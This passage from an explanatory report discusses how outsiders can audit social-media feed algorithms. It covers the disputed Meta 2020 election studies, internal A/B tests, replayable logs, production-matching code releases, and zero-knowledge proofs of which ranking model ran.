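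Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Guess and his co-authors stood by their overall conclusions. They said they had made their comparison with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not apply it to other periods. Their paper had warned in general terms that a different ranking system might have given different results. The article also reports that Meta told Thorp it had been forthcoming about the measures, and that Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

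The replies and the criticism can both be right. The randomised comparison is valid for the systems that Facebook was running, but readers of the paper could not tell what those systems were, even though the researchers had worked closely with the company. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, explains that congressional investigators received the full list of measures with dates, but that the public has seen descriptions of only 12, in a leaked memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure reduced the distribution of a suspected hateful post by a percentage equal to the classifier's confidence, so a post rated 40% likely to be hate speech lost 40% of its distribution. Facebook stopped demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords on 30 November and withdrew the hate-speech measure in early December. The control group therefore used several versions of the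 ranked feed in 13 weeks, and most of the details remain unpublished.

In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's researchers, reject the charge that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables. The *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that the studies relied on the platform's own classifiers and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

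Researchers are still publishing new papers from the 2020 data. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure to these sources for all active US adults on both platforms and found that it was low on average but highly concentrated. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from such sources. In an accompanying experiment with nearly 16,000 volunteers, removing these sources' posts for three months reduced exposure by about 70% and had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes. The emergency measures affected this experiment's control group too. A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing falsehoods at least twice, so the study could not measure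 exposure to falsehoods they had missed.

New experiments of this kind are less likely. Jackson reports that Meta had no such partnership for the 2024 election. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Munger doubts that Meta would agree to one again and says an exact repetition is impossible because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much. Instagram, for instance, moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021. Meta has also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, which the experiment with untrustworthy sources relied on.

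### Opening up internal A/B tests

Platforms do not need a special partnership to produce this kind of evidence, since they constantly test new versions of their feeds. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI (available through OECD.AI), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) propose that outsiders help design these tests and see the results. After reviewing the alternatives, they considered internal tests far better than any method available to outsiders. A company can include any of its users instead of relying on volunteers, and nobody has to remember to stay on an assigned feed.

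A/B tests can also connect implementation to operation. If two versions differ only in the reply weight and the company assigns users at random, the weight causes the differences between the two groups' feeds, including any that arise later from users' reactions. Facebook's leaked tests of "downstream MSI" gave this kind of evidence about one component. But the groups can influence each other, as at Twitter, and if both versions learn from the same pool of user data, the test will miss part of what would happen if everyone had the new version.

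Knott and colleagues describe a study in three phases. First, outside researchers agree with the company's engineers, lawyers and managers on a question, a method and the form of publication. They register the hypothesis in advance so that the company cannot report only the results it likes. Some of the researchers then join the company under a confidentiality agreement to check that the study goes as planned. Finally, both sides publish a paper. The report doesn't estimate the cost, but the negotiations alone would take a lot of expensive staff time.

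Knott and colleagues suggest reanalysing the records of past tests, as Twitter did. This would take less work than running new experiments. It also suits their own subject, extremist content, because platforms remove such posts as soon as they identify them. A live experiment may therefore find hardly any, while old records can include users' reactions to posts that the platform only recognised as extremist later.

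The main weakness is that the company decides which versions to test. If it never tried a feed without viewing time as a signal, no archive will show what such a feed would do. Outsiders could ask for new experiments, but the company would have to agree or a regulator would have to compel it. In autumn 2022 the US and New Zealand governments announced a pilot with Twitter, Microsoft and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot had not yet begun when the report went to press, as news broke of Musk's takeover of Twitter.

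### Logs that allow a feed to be replayed

An A/B test gives averages, so it can't explain why one user saw one post. For that, an auditor needs a record of the request, including the candidates, the information the model received about each one (on X, this includes Grok's stored labels), the model version, the user's experiment group, the settings, the predictions, the scores and the filters that removed any candidates. The auditor can then run the stored version of the model on the stored inputs and check whether it produces the same order. If it does, the auditor can change one input and run it again.

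Bekavac and Mayer propose this test for X's blue checkmark. Suppose a paying author's post scored 0.26 and ranked fourth, but scores 0.22 and ranks ninth with the checkmark signal off. The checkmark then added 0.04 to the score for that request. Repeating the test over thousands of requests would show whether the model generally favours paying authors.

The result would still cover only the signal's direct effect. If the checkmark gave the author more reach in 2023, it may also have brought followers and replies, which the model also uses. Those would remain after the signal was switched off. Replay also cannot continue past the first changed feed, because the log contains no reactions to posts the user did not see. Knott and colleagues note that companies train models of user behaviour to estimate such reactions, and use them to compare possible recommenders without a live test. An auditor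 could use these models too, but would then have to trust the company's simulation of its users as well as its records.

The models are the main storage problem. If a system scores 500 posts per request and makes 30 predictions for each, at four bytes per prediction, the predictions take up 60 kilobytes. For a sample of a million users who open the app ten times a day, that is 600 gigabytes a day, which a large platform could easily keep. An hourly copy of a 200-terabyte model would take up 4,800 terabytes a day. The platform could instead store only the parameters that the sampled requests used, but it would have to plan for this before the auditor arrived.

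Logs are also the most intrusive form of access described here, because they record what individuals saw and how the platform expected them to react.

### Releases that match production

Much of the uncertainty about X's code comes from values and dates that the company could publish without exposing anyone's viewing history. Bekavac and Mayer ask for four additions to a release like the one of September 2025:

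- the production values of the settings, including those for each experiment group
- a manifest of the pipelines that actually serve the feed, with unused code removed or marked
- documentation of the language model's labels, with the prompts and the error rates for each label
- version numbers that follow the production system, so that auditors can date their findings

The settings would show an auditor which of the visible mechanisms were active and how strong they were. The manifest would prevent false alarms like the 36 undefined parameters. Matching versions would let researchers compare a test of the feed with the code from the same week, which was impossible for the tests of X in November 2024. X has moved some way towards this since August 2026 by publishing its weights and updating them often.

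*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) discusses a more modest measure, a public log of all major changes to a recommender, along with a notice whenever a platform is operating under emergency settings. Such a log would have shown readers of Guess's study when each of Facebook's 63 changes began and ended. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers had registered their experiment in advance, while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms even afterwards. A company that knows what researchers will measure could adjust its feed to look better, though Bagchi and colleagues do not say that Meta did so.

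These disclosures take less work than a joint experiment, and the objection about helping spammers applies mainly to thresholds and prompts. But the disclosures describe only implementation. Stray and colleagues note that a high weight on one type of post does not mean users will see much of it, because this also depends on how many such posts people write. Outsiders would also still have to trust that the live feed uses the released code and settings.

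### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can partly replace that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A platform could use one to prove that a particular model gave a post a particular score without disclosing the model's parameters. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for this called ZKAudit.

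1. The platform publishes a commitment to its training data and its trained model. A commitment is a short string computed from the data, like a fingerprint. It reveals nothing about the contents, but the platform cannot change them later without the mismatch showing.
2. The platform publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed model.
3. An auditor sends a question in the form of a function to compute, such as the score of a given post.
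4. The platform computes the answer privately and returns it with a proof that it used the committed model.
5. Anyone can check the proof, usually within milliseconds.

Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. In ZKAudit's tests on a small recommender, proving one training step on one example took 3 to 24 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 6 milliseconds.

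One demonstration is a "censorship audit", which looks for posts that a platform ranks lower than its own model would. The platform proves the scores of the disputed item and of a random sample of other items, and the auditor calculates what share of the sample scored lower. To estimate this share to within *ε*, with a probability of at most *δ* of missing by more, the required sample size is

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

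With *δ* at 10%, the paper's method needs 600 items for a margin of five percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of one point. The proofs cost $0.42 and $10.59 respectively. If a post scores higher than 95% of the sample but never appears in the feed, something other than the ranking model is keeping it out, possibly a filter, a penalty applied after scoring or a failure to retrieve the post.

A more ambitious audit, which trains the model twice with one input or setting changed and compares the recommendations, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of an S&P 500 company. The comparison is too favourable, because they trained their recommender on about 900,000 film ratings by 6,040 people from MovieLens, a public research dataset. They mention Twitter's 2023 release, which lacked the model's weights, as an example of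 the problem, but did not test their protocol on Twitter's ranking model. Even at their cost of about $0.0007 per scored item, proving the scores of all 1,700 candidates for one "For You" request would cost about $1.20, and X's model is far larger than theirs. Proving the scores for a random sample of requests would be more realistic than doing so for every feed.

*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) reported considerable progress with smaller models but described the methods of the time as far from efficient for the largest language models. This matters for feeds because X now ranks posts with a transformer adapted from Grok. The assessment is more than two years old, and the computation needed for such proofs has fallen quickly. ZKAudit, for example, was at least 95 times faster than earlier methods at proving a training step for images.

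Even if proofs took no computing power to produce, they would not be enough on their own. The platform has to publish its commitment before it knows which feeds an auditor will ask about, and use the same commitment for everybody. Otherwise, it could prove things about a model that it keeps only for auditors. A system that retrains every hour needs a new commitment every hour. Someone also has to compare the proven ranking with what users saw, for example by using records from volunteers.

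Inputs are harder to verify. A proof can show that the model gave a post a low score after receiving the label "spam", but not that the post was spam. It also does not reveal candidates that the platform left out before ranking, unless it covers retrieval too. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against manipulated training data. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which some companies would resist, though X has already published the design of Phoenix.

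Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prefer proofs to a trusted third party because they think companies and users can rarely agree on one. EU law already gives that role to the Commission's inspectors, who can examine a live system directly. Proofs would be most useful where no regulator has such powers, or where the public wants to check a regulator's or company's conclusion without seeing the model.

A proof of execution does not show whether a feed's effects are acceptable. Facebook could have attached a valid proof to every feed it served while it counted a reshare as 30 likes, and posts that provoked outrage would have spread just as far.
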